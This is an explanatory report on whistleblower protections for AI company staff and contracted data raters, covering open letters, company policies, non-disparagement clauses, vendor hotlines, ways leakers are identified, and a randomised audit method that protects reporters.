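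On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Most of the named signatories AIWI lists were researchers or research engineers.

They asked AI companies for four commitments:

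- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money a person has already earned
- to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees can raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
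- not to retaliate against current and former employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The first request reflected the experience of one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. By refusing, he risked about $2 million in shares, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing out that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline".

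The letter was written on behalf of current and former employees and did not mention contractors or vendors' staff. Its first request would help raters less, because they have no shares to lose and worry more about whether they will get another task. The second could help them a great deal if companies accepted reports from people not on their payroll.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

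In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, after the dispute over its agreements that also led to a complaint to the SEC. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the policy as quite general, with little detail on how OpenAI would protect employees who used it. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit, so an employee might reasonably wonder whose interests the team would put first.

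Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. The October 2024 version let staff anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to a designated officer. Anthropic promised to investigate these reports, protect the people who made them from retaliation, and have a way to send reports about the officer's own conduct to the board. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

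But that process covered only breaches of one policy, so the annotator with the painkiller answer would probably have had nothing to report under it, even if "staff" included her.

Transformer reported that by late 2025 Anthropic was about to publish a fuller whistleblowing policy for employees. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, wanted to know whether the policy would commit the company to publishing statistics on how many people used the reporting channel and what happened to their reports. OpenAI had made no such commitment. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a channel resolves problems or goes unused because nobody trusts it.

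Other developers were less open. Alphabet and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. Koch said one AI company, which he would not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems.

European rules encourage companies to publish their whistleblower policies but do not require it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes publishing the policy online and telling workers about it every year among its examples of a healthy risk culture, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Publication would help data workers even if the policy excluded them, because they would know not to rely on it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, but does not require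 them to open it to vendors' staff.

### Supplier codes and vendors' hotlines

Data workers are more likely to hear about a hotline run by their vendor. The vendor may have one because a client's supplier code requires it. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group that began in electronics manufacturing. Its code of conduct requires members and their direct suppliers to protect whistleblowers' identities and to give staff a way to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

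The code, written with factories in mind, defines a whistleblower as someone who discloses improper conduct by a company's employee or officer, or by a public official. That definition might cover a rater who reports that her manager told her to approve a dangerous answer, but it is less likely to cover one who reports only that the model gives such answers.

Supplier codes are also agreements between companies, so a worker usually cannot sue over a breach. The developer decides whether to enforce the code, and its strongest penalty is to end the contract. As Sama's staff in Nairobi found, when a supplier loses a client, all the workers can lose their jobs, including the person who complained.

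Microsoft's supplier code gives people at its suppliers a way to report possible violations directly to Microsoft, so a warning can bypass the vendor's managers. But a rater has to know that Microsoft is the client, and the code mainly covers suppliers' conduct rather than the safety of Microsoft's models.

Some vendors have their own hotlines. TELUS, the Canadian company behind TELUS Digital, runs an ethics line that accepts anonymous reports, and Scale AI has a support hotline. These lines are useful for complaints the vendor can handle itself, such as harassment, unpaid wages or a dishonest manager. But a report about a client's chatbot achieves nothing unless the vendor passes it to the client.

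No general rule in the United States requires a vendor to pass workers' safety concerns on to the AI developer. A developer could require this in its vendor contracts, as drug companies do with call centres. But these contracts are rarely public, so workers usually can't find out whether their vendor's contract includes this requirement.

A vendor that has to run an internal reporting channel under the EU Whistleblower Directive must also follow up reports diligently. If the breach lies in the developer's product, the vendor could hardly do that without contacting the developer. The directive forbids the vendor to reveal the worker's name outside the small group handling the report unless the worker agrees, so the vendor could forward the warning without naming the worker.

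Even a developer's own employee can struggle to get a safety concern addressed when two companies are involved. Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator, which used an OpenAI model, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. He said that Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, and that OpenAI did not reply. He then took his concerns to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. According to AIWI, Microsoft updated some of the product's safety features but never withdrew it.

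AIWI examined Jones's case and five others in which the whistleblower's name is public. All six people tried internal channels first, and in every case the company eventually changed something. This sample probably overstates how effective speaking up is, because people become well-known whistleblowers partly by getting results. It is also biased against internal channels, since somebody whose manager quickly fixed the problem would have had no reason to go public.

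### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's military work. Her contract forbade her to criticise the company for the rest of her life, but she criticised it anyway. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that Liguori had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but thought that "being sued by Google is different".

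According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), she was one of two DeepMind researchers who resigned that month over military work, and the resignations prompted UK colleagues to check their own contracts for the same clause. Dozens of employees discussed the clause internally, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that researchers began petitioning their bosses to remove the clause.

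The Google dispute was about a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even if the critic uses only public information. A confidentiality agreement protects information. Google could therefore delete the clause without letting anyone publish its trade secrets, which makes the clause harder to defend than a confidentiality agreement. One employee told The Washington Post that the public "deserves to know" about potential harms and often has no other way to find out (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

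In early November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the contract clause that bans them from criticising it after they leave. A spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the clause from contracts for new staff, and that employees could raise safety concerns through internal channels. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that employees still want the company to change existing contracts instead of relying on a statement that it won't enforce the clause.

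They have good reason to ask, because a later executive could take a different view, and a researcher deciding whether to speak will read the contract as well as the announcement. "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one employee said, as quoted by The A.V. Club. The change for new staff also seems to leave the ban in place while they work for Google.

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 already voids any contract term to the extent that it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a report that someone's health or safety is in danger. The Act's definition of a worker covers many agency staff, so it could help a British rater too. But it does not protect all criticism, and an objection to a lawful military contract might well fall outside it.

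Companies sometimes enforce non-disparagement agreements. Meta obtained an order to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from disparaging it after she published a book criticizing the company. A British member of parliament said that she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024.

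Google's concessions do not appear to extend to its vendors' staff. DeepMind's researchers also had much more bargaining power than a rater does, because they are expensive to replace and competitors want to hire them. Google responded to their complaint within days after it appeared in a national newspaper, but Ed Stackhouse and his colleagues at Appen could not get Google to discuss their conditions.

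### A survey of silence

In October 2026, Movchan Agency published a survey of people who work on AI. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 per cent had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry, and 40 per cent said they feared losing shares.

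The headline figure covers concerns about a product's capability or accuracy as well as its safety, so some of these people may have kept quiet only about exaggerated sales claims. It is unclear how many people took part or whether any of them were data workers. The answers suggest that most were not, since raters seldom attend a developer's meetings and almost none own its shares. The fear of blacklisting probably does apply to raters, many of whom depend on a few platforms for work.

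### Why data workers are easier to identify

A rater who quotes a chatbot's answer can be easier to identify than an engineer who leaks a memo sent to 500 colleagues, because only three people may have seen the answer and the platform's task log records who they were.

Developers have to work harder to identify the source of a leak. AIWI describes how OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records and identify which employees had access to the information. A similar tool could search a vendor's instructions and task logs for the source, even if the rater had avoided quoting anything.

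Vendors may also monitor people as they work. In October 2026 noyb, a European privacy group, announced complaints against Scale AI over how Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026). Scale rejects the allegations. If a platform monitors screens, a worker who opens a regulator's reporting page during a shift could reveal the report before sending it. Photographing the screen with a phone avoids that risk, but the platform can still trace the task in the picture.

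Secure drop boxes such as SecureDrop, which many newspapers use, hide where a message came from but can't remove identifying details from the message itself. A rater can reduce the risk by using a personal device away from work, describing an answer instead of quoting it, and combining examples from several weeks. But each of these precautions makes the report harder to check. The task number would be the most useful detail to an investigator, but it is also the quickest way to identify the rater.

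The best compromise may be to give an authority the task number in confidence and ask it to demand a month of records from the whole project, so that the request doesn't point the vendor to a particular task. Reporting as a group also makes individuals harder to identify. So many xAI workers spoke to Business Insider that the company could not easily trace the overall account to any one of them.

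### Audits that do not give the reporter away

An inspection can expose a whistleblower even if the reporting channel is perfectly secure. Suppose only a few people know about a fault, one of them reports it, and an inspector arrives the following week. The company never sees the report but can guess that there was one. In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) propose that inspectors choose whom to audit partly at random, so that a visit no longer proves that anyone complained.

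In their method, an auditor counts the reports about each company, or each smaller unit such as a product line or team. In every round, the auditor adds random noise to all the counts, inspects the unit with the highest noisy total, and then resets that unit's count to zero. Because the auditor must inspect a unit in every round, they may inspect one without any reports against it.

The guarantee is a form of differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what an observer can learn about one record in a set of data. Imagine two worlds that are identical except that one report exists in the first and not in the second. For any set A of possible audit sequences, the method ensures that

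Pr(A with the report) ≤ Pr(A without it) + δ.

The auditor chooses δ, a number between 0 and 1. A smaller δ means more noise and better protection. The guarantee holds even if the company knows exactly how the method works and knows about every other report.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and a vendor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular report exists. Before any audit, its best guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Richter and Kusner prove that seeing the audits can raise that chance by at most δ/2, which is 5 percentage points, to 55 per cent. If the vendor had started with a 20 per cent suspicion, it would be right 80 per cent of the time by assuming there was no report, and the audits could raise that to at most 82 per cent.

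The protection weakens if one person reports repeatedly. Five reports from the same person would have a combined δ of 0.5, and the vendor's chance of guessing correctly could rise from 50 to 75 per cent. Raters may need to report several bad answers to show a pattern, and they would be better protected if they put them all in one report.

An auditor also needs to find the right target. Randomised response, an older method, usually picks a unit at random, regardless of the reports. Richter and Kusner prove that it can never do much better than random choice. With two projects and δ at 0.1, it could pick the project with more reports at most 60 per cent of the time, even if a hundred people had complained about it.

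Adding noise to the counts works better because a large enough number of reports will outweigh the noise. Take the same two projects, with one audit a month for a year and no reports about the second project. The paper's formulas give these chances that the first audit goes to the right place:

| Reports about the first project | Chance that the auditor picks it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 74% |
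| 20 | more than 99% |

Given these numbers, the method would not suit a small project team. If four annotators each sent one report and the other project had a few complaints of its own, the chance of the annotators' project being chosen for inspection would be barely better than even. A single annotator with strong evidence of a dangerous fault would make almost no difference. The method also counts reports without weighing their seriousness, so twenty complaints about a confusing form would outrank one about an answer that could kill someone. An auditor could handle emergencies separately, but an emergency inspection would not have the same guarantee.

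The auditor's questions could also expose the annotator. Richter and Kusner warn that their guarantee does not cover audits with a very narrow scope, leaks from access logs, or retaliation based on other information. If the auditor visits a team of four and asks about one painkiller answer, the vendor can identify her from its task log, even though the project was chosen at random.

The proposal would work better for an authority that regularly inspected large vendors, each with hundreds of raters, and asked all of them for the same broad set of records. Such an authority would need money to inspect companies that had done nothing wrong, and workers would have to trust it with their reports. Richter and Kusner tested the method only in simulations because they could not get data from real audits.
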